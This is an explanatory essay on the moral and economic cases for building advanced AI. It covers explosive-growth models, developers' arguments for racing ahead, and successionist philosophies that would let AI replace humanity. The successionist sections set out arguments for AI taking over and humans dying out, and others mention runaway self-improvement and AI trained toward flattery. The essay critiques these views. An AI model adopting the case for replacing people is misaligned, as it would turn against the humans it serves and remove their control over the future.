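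Altman (2021), in *Moore's Law for Everything*, predicted that AI would push the price of many kinds of labour towards zero and create "phenomenal wealth". He warned that most people would end up worse off unless governments changed their policies to share it. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, says that OpenAI is buying huge amounts of computing power, despite its relatively small revenue, because it believes in universal prosperity. OpenAI has commercial reasons to say this, since it sells AI, but the belief would also help explain the spending.

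Altman has predicted that gross domestic product might plummet in a "forever deflationary world", according to Fortune (2026). If a machine gives legal advice for $1 instead of $500, people may spend less on advice even though they get more of it. But economists adjust for falling prices when they measure real growth, so real output should still rise.

### How growth could accelerate without limit

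The largest claims about prosperity come from economists' models of how ideas produce growth. Only one person can use a particular tractor at a time, but any number of farmers can use a better method of ploughing. A simple version of these models is

dA/dt = A^φ · R^λ

A is the stock of ideas, which economists measure by how much an economy can produce with a given amount of labour and machinery. dA/dt is the speed at which A grows, and R is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra effort helps. If λ is 1, twice as much research produces ideas twice as fast. If it is lower, twice as much research produces ideas less than twice as fast, because some of the extra researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent φ (phi) measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old ideas help people find new ones, as the microscope did, and negative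 if people have already found the easy ideas.

While people do the research, R can't grow much faster than the number of researchers. Suppose instead that machines do it, and that better ideas produce more and better machines, so that R grows in step with A. Replacing R with A gives dA/dt = A^(φ+λ). If φ + λ is 1, ideas grow by a constant percentage each year. If it is less than 1, the percentage falls, and if it is more than 1, the percentage rises without limit. The table shows how long A takes to double if it starts by growing at 2% a year.

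| φ + λ | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 41 years | 59 years | 83 years |
| 1 | 35 years | 35 years | 35 years |
| 1.5 | 29 years | 21 years | 15 years |

In the bottom row, the doubling time shrinks so quickly that infinitely many doublings fit into a century. Nothing real becomes infinite, so something the equation leaves out would have to stop the process, and we can't tell from the equation when that would happen.

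AI already does some of the research work. OpenAI (2026) reported that by mid-August its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, at the prices it charges customers, and that the heaviest tenth of users were each using more than $7,000 a day. These figures measure use, which could rise a long way without a matching rise in discoveries.

In 2018 the economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed that AI able to automate research could speed up growth and, under certain conditions, make it explosive. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) summarises their main reservation, which is that an economy may depend on a few essential tasks that machines cannot improve, so growth could stay modest even if machines did almost everything else. How much such tasks would limit growth is one of the main disputes about the size of the benefits.

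Erdil and Besiroglu, who worked at the research organisation Epoch AI, define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30% a year, which would double it in under three years. The condition that φ + λ exceeds 1 is equivalent to λ/(1 − φ) exceeding 1, and they rely on an estimate from American data that puts this ratio at only about 0.32. New ideas have become harder to find so quickly that, on this evidence, automating research would not be enough to make growth explode.

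They therefore add a second loop, in which the economy reinvests its output in more machines. Let β (beta) be the percentage by which output rises when machines increase by 1%. Growth explodes if 0.32 + β is more than 1, so β must exceed 0.68. Today it is about 0.3, because machines need people to work with them. If AI could do the people's jobs too, twice as many machines could produce nearly twice as much, and β would be close to 1. So explosive growth would require AI that can replace workers in most of the economy, including factories and building sites.

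Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could explode without any new ideas if AI workers were cheap enough to build. Using a best guess of the human brain's computing power, they estimate that an AI that does one person's work would cost about $15,000. An economy that reinvested 20% of its output could then grow by more than 30% a year. The result depends heavily on that guess. At $150,000 per AI worker, their formula would require the economy to reinvest everything it produced.

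They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth before 2100 at "about even", but warn against much confidence in that figure. Governments might restrict AI, or land and energy might run short. Their models also describe economies growing at a few per cent a year, and may not hold at ten times that rate.

Shah and colleagues also think a runaway loop of automated research is plausible, but they discuss it as a safety problem because faster progress would leave very little time to notice and correct anything that went wrong. Amodei's medical forecast needs only a tenfold speed-up in biology, so it could come true without explosive growth.

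### The victims of not building

Before medicine learns to cure a disease, people die of it, as Amodei's father did. If a disease kills a million people a year and AI would bring a cure 30 years sooner, abandoning AI would mean 30 million more deaths. Nobody can name these people in advance, or know afterwards which of them an earlier cure would have saved. They are easier to overlook than the victims of an accident, but their deaths matter just as much.

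This is the main moral argument for building AI, and it needs no unusual philosophy. Amodei starts from the idea that "children shouldn't die of disease if we can prevent it", and adds that everyone's children deserve this equally. Anyone who wants to stop AI development has to accept that some people will probably die as a result. But if AI killed everyone, the people it might have cured would die too, so concern for life is a reason both for and against building it.

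The argument is stronger against a permanent ban than against a pause. In the example, delaying the cure by a year leads to a million deaths, and never finding it leads to a million every year. Many poor people die of diseases that medicine can already treat, because the treatment never reaches them, and more research is not their most urgent need.

OpenAI places a limit on what the benefits can justify. Its essay *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, says it is "imperative to continue building smarter AI", citing scientific discovery, new treatments and national security. It also calls for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the company also said it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control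 of the future.

The humanitarian case also does not explain why any particular company should build AI. Amodei writes that strong market forces make the basic development of AI and many of its benefits seem inevitable. If other developers would produce the cures anyway, Anthropic can justify taking part only by what it would do differently.

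## The case for building it before someone less careful does

Founders of AI companies usually justify taking part by comparing themselves with whoever would otherwise lead. Their argument goes like this:

1. Someone will build very powerful AI soon, whatever any one developer decides.
2. Whoever builds it first, or builds the strongest systems, will have a large say in how it behaves and who controls it.
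3. Careful developers at the frontier can make it safer by doing research on the most capable models, setting standards that others follow and advising lawmakers.
4. So careful people should build it.

The conclusion also assumes that careful developers don't add more danger by joining the competition than their care removes. Supporters rarely list this assumption, and most of the objections are about it.

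### Why the three companies began

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010, when they had few rivals. They mainly hoped to understand intelligence and use it to solve other scientific problems. When they sold the company to Google in 2014, they asked for an ethics board and a ban on military uses, so they evidently believed builders could shape what others did with their work.

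OpenAI's founders relied much more on the claim that someone would build it anyway. In a May 2015 email that became public in their later lawsuit, Altman told Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They and others launched OpenAI that December. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it had to be at the cutting edge of AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient".

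The charter also promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. This promise follows from the argument, since someone who builds AI only to forestall careless people has no reason to beat careful ones. Desmarais (2026) points out in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that OpenAI's 2026 principles do not mention stepping aside. In them, Altman says only that he expects periods when OpenAI will have to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers before going further. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026.

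Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) explains their reasons. They would have preferred the transition to advanced AI to take centuries, but felt they had to prepare for "the outcomes we anticipate and not the ones we hope for". Their main argument was that safety research needs frontier models. Some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods, such as having two models debate in front of a human judge, work only with large models. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, proving it will require large models.

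These are good reasons for safety researchers to have access to frontier models, but weaker reasons for founding a company that sells such models. Anthropic replies that outsiders who can only send questions to a model cannot retrain it or properly study its inner workings. A law could make developers give outside researchers that access, which would achieve much the same thing without adding another competitor. Matuschak, in *Anthropic – Core Views on AI Safety*, objects that the company's founders do not discuss their own incentives to speed up, or explain why other developers would pay attention to their safety work.

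In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied its safety measures to what its models could do. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI, reports that eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies and that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. This is the best evidence that a careful developer can set norms, though we can't tell from a company's published policy how much safer its models are.

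### Starting early in order to go slowly

Altman argued in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) that releasing a series of gradually stronger systems gives people and governments time to adapt, and leaves fewer occasions when the world has only one chance to get things right. He also thought a slower "takeoff", the period in which the first AGI gives way to far more capable successors, would be easier to make safe.

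Many people at OpenAI believed the safest combination was an early AGI and a slow takeoff, according to the version of Altman's essay reposted as *Sam Altman Planning for AGI and beyond*. One of their reasons was "compute overhang", computing power that nobody has yet used to train a model. If all developers stopped for five years while the number of available chips doubled every year, the first to start again could use 32 times as much computing power as before, and might skip several stages that would otherwise have come one at a time.

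The argument is reasonable but has limits. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes the case for it and mentions ways it could fail, such as a sudden advance in chips or a surge in investment that speeds up the takeoff even if developers started early. Extra years of preparation might also be worth more than a smoother path. The argument favoured starting while chips were scarce, and it does much less to justify making them plentiful. If AI learns to improve itself when data centres are already enormous, the last stage could be very fast. Altman himself expected the final stages to go quickly, and thought developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical points.

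OpenAI's leaders trace their gradual releases to GPT-2, a language model whose full version they held back in 2019 for fear of misuse. Altman now calls the fear misplaced, but credits it with leading the company to this strategy. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, disagrees that the company was too cautious. He argues that it was already following the strategy when it released GPT-2 in stages, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*. Either way, learning from releases works only while the mistakes are small enough to recover from.

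### How each new builder sped up the others

The three companies have repeatedly given one another reasons to hurry. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build GPT. At OpenAI, several of Anthropic's future founders worked out scaling laws, which show that models improve predictably with more data and computing power, and then led the training of GPT-3. Their work showed that spending more money reliably produced better models, which gave everyone else a reason to spend more.

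Anthropic tried to hold back. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. In November OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google hurried out its own chatbot and merged its two AI laboratories within five months. Anthropic then released Claude too, explaining that the model was no longer far ahead of what the public already had. Its restraint seems to have delayed this competition by a few months at most.

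Anthropic's founders probably sped up AI development, but nobody knows whether it was by months or years. *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* blames them for speeding up the field but acknowledges that Ilya Sutskever, who was not part of their group, officially directed the scaling of OpenAI's models. Google also had the people and the chips to do the same work.

Whether a careful company lowers the risk by joining the race to build superintelligence depends on how much the extra competition makes companies hurry. Suppose, for illustration, that a careless company that built it would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a careful one 10%. If the careful company stays out, the careless one builds it and the risk is 20%. If the careful company joins and has a 60% chance of building it first, the risk falls to 14%. But if the competition makes both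 companies hurry, and this raises each one's risk by half, the total becomes 21%, and it would have been safer for the careful company to stay out. With these numbers, joining lowers the total risk only if hurrying raises each company's risk by less than about 43%.

The first premise matters just as much. Suppose there was a 30% chance that nobody would have built superintelligence if the careful company had stayed out. The risk if the company stays out is then 70% of 20%, which is also 14%, so joining doesn't reduce the risk even if nobody hurries.

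### Who counts as careful

Almost any developer can make this argument about itself. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders came to distrust OpenAI. Musk started xAI in 2023 and Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in 2024, each promising a safer approach than OpenAI, which both had left. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, as saying that Anthropic's decision to build AI "makes it okay for anybody to build AI". Rob Miles, who was debating him, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

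Careless developers can also use this argument. That doesn't prove careful ones should stay out, but it does make a developer's good opinion of itself very weak evidence, so outsiders need some way to check. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* asks readers to imagine an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists want once climate change becomes a real threat. Environmentalists would welcome the promise, but they would notice that the company was still drilling.

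Some critics doubt that the developers mean what they say. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of frightening people to win regulations that suited it. Albergotti thought Anthropic's leaders were sincere. But even sincere leaders have investors, and the companies' promises have tended to weaken as the sums at stake have grown.

In 2023 Altman cited OpenAI's structure as a protection against bad incentives. It capped shareholders' returns and let a non-profit body override the shareholders. The company removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, though the non-profit kept formal control. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement. In February 2025 Google withdrew its public promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance,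 and Hassabis co-signed the announcement.

There is evidence on the other side too. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the American military unrestricted use of its models, Desmarais writes. The government labelled the company a supply chain risk and ordered federal employees to stop using Claude. So a developer can keep to a principle even when the government penalises it. On 28 February OpenAI signed its own deal with the Department of War, as we would expect if the argument's first premise were true.

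### The pledge to pause

Anthropic dropped its most important safety promise in the same month, in a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the original policy, the company had committed to pause training and release if its models became capable of catastrophic harm and its safety measures could not reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

Anthropic explained the change in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) as a response to a collective action problem, in which each participant's sensible choice depends on what the others do. If one developer paused and others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

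A second reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that Anthropic had an incentive not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because the admission could force the company to pause.

The old promise was also weaker than many people thought. The first version let Anthropic loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, it could do so whenever a rival was about to reach a dangerous level without equivalent protections. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, but that people could easily think it had bound itself.

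Anthropic's old policy promised strong measures but allowed the company to weaken them if rivals did less. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises more modest measures and will adopt the strongest only if rivals do the same or it has a clear lead. It kept all its existing protections and added regular public reports on the risks of its models. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

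Williams and Freund were unhappy about the change at first, but came to think that an honest policy was better than a promise Anthropic would probably not have kept. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. They also argue that if the problem is one of collective action, Anthropic should push harder for laws that bind everyone. It did so in June, when Amodei called for compulsory outside testing of frontier models and for government power to block dangerous ones.

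Being honest about the promise does not solve the problem. The argument for building AI before someone less careful does began as a reason for careful people to enter the field, and Anthropic now uses it as a reason not to commit to stopping. If every developer will pause only when the others do, someone has to arrange for them all to pause together.

### Coxon's charge and Anthropic's answer

When Coxon resigned in September, he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives by building systems that could improve themselves. Anthropic had already accepted in a June post that slowing down recursive self-improvement would be good, but said that if this "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically, it could leave everyone less safe".

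A Bloomberg columnist, writing in Mint, called this reasoning circular and asked why an intelligence explosion would be safer if it started at Anthropic. A plausible answer is that a careful company with a lead can use some of it for safety work, while a company level with its rivals would fall behind if it did the same. But Anthropic would have to be willing to give up part of its lead, and the time would have to be enough. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence makes it doubtful that the time would be enough.

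In a 2023 essay, Anthropic wrote that if alignment turned out to be practically impossible, its job would be to prove this and call for a halt. The columnist's other conclusion, that by Anthropic's logic nothing could make it stop, therefore goes too far. However, Anthropic has never specified how much evidence would be enough, and it warned in the same essay that the worst case might look like the best case until very powerful systems existed.

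### The same argument between states

Governments and company leaders also apply the argument to countries, usually casting China as the careless rival. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei imagines a country with 100 million artificial geniuses, including 10 million working on military strategy and 10 million on weapons. He says that fighting it with AI three years behind could be like sending medieval swordsmen against Second World War Marines. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips among its members, denies them to adversaries and gradually attracts other countries. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* calls this "Cold War logic in AI clothing".

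The American government has used similar language with less emphasis on safety. In February 2025 Vice-President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. That July the White House published an action plan, *Winning the Race*, which proposed lighter regulation, faster permits for data centres and exports of American AI to allies. By June 2026 Trump had signed an executive order that Amodei welcomed as a small step towards a larger government role.

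Two published Chinese plans set targets for using AI throughout the economy, but neither sets a date for superintelligence. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aims for AI devices and agents to reach 70% adoption by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Published plans may leave out a government's real ambitions, and the founder of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, has said that AGI is his company's goal. Still, Americans who justify haste by saying that China is racing to build superintelligence need better evidence than these plans.

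The fear that the leading power will build its own values into AI has more support. Since 2023 Chinese rules have required public chatbots to reflect "core socialist values", and the American plan called for officials to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. But if a country's engineers don't know how to align a superintelligence, it makes little difference whose values they try to build into it.

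Even an aligned system would serve whoever controlled it, and that might not be a democratic public. Amodei worries that AI will soon be too powerful to entrust fully to either governments or companies, and wants courts and legislatures to check both. Desmarais reports that Altman has compared AGI to a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things". Altman proposes sharing the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring.

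## The case for making minds better than ours for their own sake

People who hold the successor view would let better artificial minds take our place. Unlike people who argue about who should control AI, they do not assume that somebody should. They value better minds for what those minds would be, whether or not they were useful to us.

No leading company says it is building AI to make better minds for their own sake, but some people in the industry take the idea seriously. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium in New York in September 2025 about creating a "worthy successor" to humanity. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Afterwards, a researcher from a major AI company told the reporter that he could accept human extinction because AI learns from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense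 live on. But Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said at the symposium that he wanted AI to remain a tool.

### Better at what

An argument that machines will be cleverer than people needs a further premise to establish that they will be morally better, and another to establish that they should take over. People can easily overlook both premises.

Suppose artificial minds come to know more than people and better predict the consequences of their actions. That would make them behave better only if knowledge improves conduct. Sometimes it does, since people do a lot of harm through ignorance. But knowledge also helps people do harm, as when a torturer knows what hurts or a swindler knows what his victims will believe.

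Even if machines were kinder and fairer than we are, it would not follow that they should replace us, just as being kinder and fairer than your neighbour gives you no right to his house. The argument needs another premise, such as that land and energy should go to whoever can do the most good with them, or that people do so much harm that the world would be better off without them.

"Better" can also mean better off. A being might have a much happier life than ours without being any wiser or kinder, and some arguments for replacement require only that it be happier.

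### Machines as children

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the most influential early case in *Mind Children* (1988). He argued that modern people differ from their ancestors of 10,000 years ago mainly in culture and hardly at all in their genes. Culture still depends on human brains and bodies, but machines that could maintain and improve themselves would carry it on without us. He compared this to a theory that life began as clay crystals, and that carbon molecules first aided the crystals and later replaced them. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, a 2025 essay by the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit, quotes a later passage in which Moravec calls these machines "ourselves in more potent form". Moravec thought people should give them every advantage and then bow out.

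The economist Robin Hanson thinks AIs are literally our descendants. In *Who Are Your "Descendants"?* he uses the word as the general theory of natural selection does, for later things that resemble the earlier things that caused them, with or without DNA. Evolved creatures tend to indulge their descendants, even those who differ from them, and to be more wary of rivals who live alongside them, however similar. Hanson counts future AIs as descendants because they are inheriting nearly everything in our culture that they can.

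His definition of descendants is too broad to settle what we owe them. He accepts that if someone kicks a pebble into other pebbles, the other pebbles' movements are technically descendants of the kick, though not very valuable ones. A reader objected under the post that people care about particular human beings and humanity in general, and rarely about descendants as such. AIs would also live alongside people and compete with them for land and electricity, at least for a while.

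*Why I am not a successionist* uses a parable to contrast two ways chimpanzees could be succeeded. In one, they evolve into us. In the other, they raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The llamas might be admirable, but the chimpanzees would have no descendants in the ordinary sense. Parents accept that their children will outlive them, but nearly all would object to an adopted heir whose arrival meant that their other children had no heirs.

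### Beings without our vices

The philosopher Eric Dietrich, in *Homo sapiens 2.0* (2011), starts from human wickedness. He thinks people become moral by making a "Copernican turn", in which a child learns that other beings have fears and hopes like hers, and that since she matters, they matter too. This takes sympathy as well as reasoning. Dietrich thinks we have a duty to get better at morality, though not at mathematics, because until we improve morally we will go on doing horrible things to one another and to animals.

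He then argues that evolution has limited how far we can improve. It left us with strong preferences for our relatives, our own group and mating, and he traces stepfathers' abuse of children, racism and rape to these preferences. He thinks machines without this past could preserve what is good about humanity, such as art and science, and leave out the rest. He concludes that we should build them and then "exit, stage left".

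Dietrich's biological argument is weaker than he suggests. Other researchers strongly dispute the evolutionary explanation of rape in particular. And an inherited tendency doesn't determine how often people act on it. In western Europe the murder rate has fallen to a tenth or less of its late medieval level, far too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. It is also odd that Dietrich cites the abolition of slavery as moral progress and then concludes that there is little more to come.

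A machine could also lack our vices without having any virtues. Dietrich doesn't think intelligence alone would make a machine moral. He says its makers must add sympathy, which he expects to arise once a conscious machine understands that others matter, and so he concludes that the machines "wouldn't kill us". But a machine could understand that people have hopes without caring about them, and making it care is much of what alignment researchers are trying to do.

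Dietrich wrote when human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and he pictured machines that people would design from scratch. Today's models learn from human writing, which is full of lies, feuds and cruelty, so they don't start out free of these faults. Training can also reward bad habits, such as telling people what they want to hear.

If all this went well and the machines turned out to be powerful and kinder than we are, they could presumably stop people from harming one another and the rest of nature without people having to die out. Dietrich says that once such machines exist, our continued existence would be "at best pointless", but it would not be pointless to the people living it.

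### Shiller's argument, premise by premise

The most careful argument for replacement is by the philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). It does not depend on humanity being wicked. In outline:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds with any morally relevant feature of ours, including consciousness and the capacity for love.
2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out our main defects, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
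3. Where we can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at comparatively low cost to ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.
4. Resources are limited, and artificial creatures would get much better lives out of them than people do.
5. Humanity could die out in relative comfort.
6. So, once such creatures are possible, we should arrange our own extinction and leave the resources to them.

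The change Shiller describes could happen by each generation being smaller than the last. He does not want anyone to die early, and he does not want governments to force the change on people or forbid them to have children. He calls it "the good and decent thing" to do, but leaves open whether it would be a duty.

The moral part of Shiller's argument rests mostly on his principle about future generations, which he defends with an example about climate change. Most people think it wrong to enrich ourselves by wrecking the climate. But a different energy policy would change who meets and which children are born. Those who suffer in the hotter world would not have existed in the cooler one, so if their lives are worth living, wrecking the climate did not make them worse off. If it is still wrong, the reason must be that we chose a future with less well-being over one with more. Shiller argues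 that for the same reason we should choose better futures as well as avoid worse ones, and that it makes no difference whether the people in them are made of flesh.

Shiller's argument is hard to refute by finding a flaw in its logic. One could reply that we should make sure whoever exists lives well, but have no duty to create one sort of being instead of another. That distinction is hard to maintain when almost everything we do changes who will exist. One could also reply that the climate example compares two futures for humanity, so the principle it supports is about how to carry on a human world. Shiller would ask why the principle should be limited to human futures, and any answer depends on whether we may favour our own kind.

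We may lose much more than Shiller assumes. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that much of what people do would lose its point if they learned that humanity was about to end, even if they would live out their own full lives. Cancer researchers and novelists work partly for people not yet born. Shiller expects the last humans to have their artificial progeny for company. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher strengthens Shiller's case by arguing that such progeny could provide the continuing human-like lives that give our own lives meaning. Whether they would do so for most people is a question about psychology, and most people alive today would probably say no.

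Shiller considers and rejects several objections. One is that struggle and imperfection make life good. He replies that designers could include them, and that it would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery. His answer to those who value diversity is that artificial minds could vary much more than people do, and that we could also keep a small human population. He acknowledges that readers may find the conclusion unacceptable and infer that at least one of the argument's assumptions is wrong.

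### Minds that get more out of life

In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom describe in more detail how much better off artificial minds might be. They use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that gets far more well-being than a person does from the same resources. A digital mind might be cheap to run, feel more intense pleasure or spend much less of its time in pain. It might also think faster. If one cost as much to keep as a person but thought 1,000 times as fast, it would have 1,000 years of experience for each of ours. Even if each of those years were worth only a tenth of a human year, it would get 100 times as much well-being from the same money.

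This resembles a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, who imagined a "utility monster" that enjoyed everything so much that a utilitarian would have to give it everyone else's resources. Nozick meant it as an objection to utilitarianism. Shulman and Bostrom point out that engineers might build such a being.

They compare giving all resources to humans, all to super-beneficiaries, or 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, and do not conclude that the super-beneficiaries should have everything. Someone who wants as much total well-being as possible would find the last arrangement about 99.99% as good as giving them everything. It could also be very good for people. If AI made the economy 10,000 times larger, 0.01% of it would equal everything the world produces today. On these numbers, the successors would gain almost nothing from our extinction, while we would lose everything. The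 compromise works only if the machines keep to it willingly or can be made to.

### Sutton's inevitability and Faggella's worthy successor

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, in 2025. He argues that succession from humans to AI is inevitable because humanity has no single government or agreed view that could prevent it. He says researchers will work out how intelligence works and go beyond the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. In *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) calls AI "the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe" and wants people to embrace it with courage and pride.

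The last step of this argument is doubtful as a general rule, since the cleverest people in a country rarely run it. Sutton could reply that people differ very little in intelligence compared with the gap between people and chimpanzees, whose survival now depends largely on us. But even if succession were certain, that would not make it good, just as death is inevitable and people still reasonably try to postpone it.

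Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming AI successors. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that whether to feel kinship with AI or horror at it seemed to him like a choice. He thinks the world's present state is "pretty bad" and that most people have little control over it anyway. He also said that insisting things must always go well for us because we were here first would be a kind of entitlement. Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, and that people would worry about handing power to a future generation of them. We can't judge from kinship alone whether a successor will be any good. Nor can we assume that a change from a bad state of affairs will be an improvement, since, as Patel observed, the Bolshevik Revolution was such a change.

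In the same conversation, Sutton said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed, and that it is "kind of aggressive" to demand that the whole future go one's own way. But in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), he says, "Biological extinction, that's not the point," because understanding and consciousness can continue "without meat humans". Few people have agreed to extinction, so this is hard to reconcile with his view that change should be voluntary. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of AI, told the magazine that people who think like this want to play dice with humanity's future, and that he thought it should be a crime.

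Daniel Faggella, the market researcher who organised the New York symposium, is choosier. He describes consciousness as a flame and humanity as a torch that carries it. He thinks we should let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and have kinds of experience we cannot imagine. He also runs a series of interviews about which posthuman minds "deserve to steer the future", in the words of the page for his *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*. His two main criteria for a worthy successor are that it is conscious and that it keeps developing new abilities and forms of its own accord, which he calls autopoiesis. A machine that defeated us but felt nothing would fail his test, so his view does not support building whatever is quickest to build.

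Faggella's two criteria include little about how a successor should treat anyone. A conscious tyrant that never stopped inventing things would meet both. He might reply that kindness is a human notion and that a greater mind may have found something better, but then it is unclear what he is asking us to admire.

Google co-founder Larry Page made the best-known remark on the subject, but we know of it only through other people. According to Vox, Page accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" in 2015 because Musk did not want digital minds to take over. The physicist Max Tegmark, who says he was present, told the story in *Life 3.0* (2017). In his account, Page defended digital life as the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and called Musk speciesist for treating minds as inferior because they were made of silicon. Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk dates the quarrel to 2013.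 Musk has often repeated the story, which suits him because it helps explain why he co-founded OpenAI as a rival to Google.

Musk's position has since become less clear. On 5 October 2026, he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader" (Torres, 2026, *Would the Singularity Foment War?*). A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main system and then has no further function. Many people took him to mean that machines should replace us, but one joking sentence is weak evidence of what he believes.

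### Would anybody be there?

Shiller and Faggella both require the new minds to be conscious, and so does Dietrich, because sympathy is a feeling. Moravec's and Hanson's arguments from descent don't strictly require consciousness, but they lose most of their appeal without it. Bostrom once described a future full of technological marvels but without conscious experience as a Disneyland with no children. A few philosophers think that achievement or knowledge has value even if nobody is aware of it, but they would still find it hard to explain why such achievements should replace billions of people who can enjoy their own.

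Dietrich thinks consciousness comes "for free" with human-level intelligence, because we are intelligent machines and we are conscious. This shows that an intelligent machine can be conscious, but not that every one must be, just as aeroplanes can fly without flapping their wings as birds do. Shiller has a better argument. If engineers copied the function of each neuron and connected the copies the same way, the result would behave as we do for much the same reasons, and it would be strange to deny that it had similar experiences. However, this argument doesn't apply to present models, because they aren't copies of brains.

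We can't find out whether AI models are conscious by asking them, because neither a yes nor a no would be worth much as evidence. They have learned from human writing how conscious beings talk, and would probably talk that way whether or not they felt anything. Their makers also train them what to say about themselves. Kulveit thinks commercial pressure favours models that deny being conscious, while in less supervised settings the AI characters that claim to be conscious get more attention and protection from users.

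Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They listed features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a shared "workspace" that makes information available to many parts of a system at once. They then examined how some AI systems worked to see whether they had these features. They found no strong candidate for consciousness among the systems of that time and no obvious technical barrier to building one. But they assumed that the right kind of computation is enough for consciousness. According to integrated information theory, which many neuroscientists reject and some prominent ones defend, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware. If so, an ordinary digital computer would have almost no consciousness even if it simulated a whole brain.

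The case for replacement can survive uncertainty about whether machines are conscious. Suppose a machine's life would be worth ten human lives if the machine is conscious, and nothing if it is not. Anyone who maximises expected value would then favour replacing people once the chance of machine consciousness passed 10%. At 11%, replacement would carry an 89% chance of leaving a world in which nobody experiences anything. Machines of one design would probably be either all conscious or all unconscious, so building more of them would not reduce the risk. Few people would accept that bet on everybody's behalf, and sharing the world with the machines would make it unnecessary.

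### Better by whose standard

Even conscious successors might want things that seem worthless to us. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded one of the first AI alignment organisations, argued in *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it inherits human values in detail. He thought that losing one part of our values can sometimes destroy nearly everything the other parts make worthwhile. A mind with all our values except our dislike of boredom, for example, might find the single best experience and repeat it forever. Another mind might have all our favourite feelings but not care whether they were about anything real, so it might enjoy the feeling of friendship without having any friends.

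Yudkowsky allowed that values could change, but he argued that calling a change an improvement requires a standard, and that ours exists only in human brains. A machine that did not inherit that standard would drift away from our values without getting closer to anything we have reason to call better.

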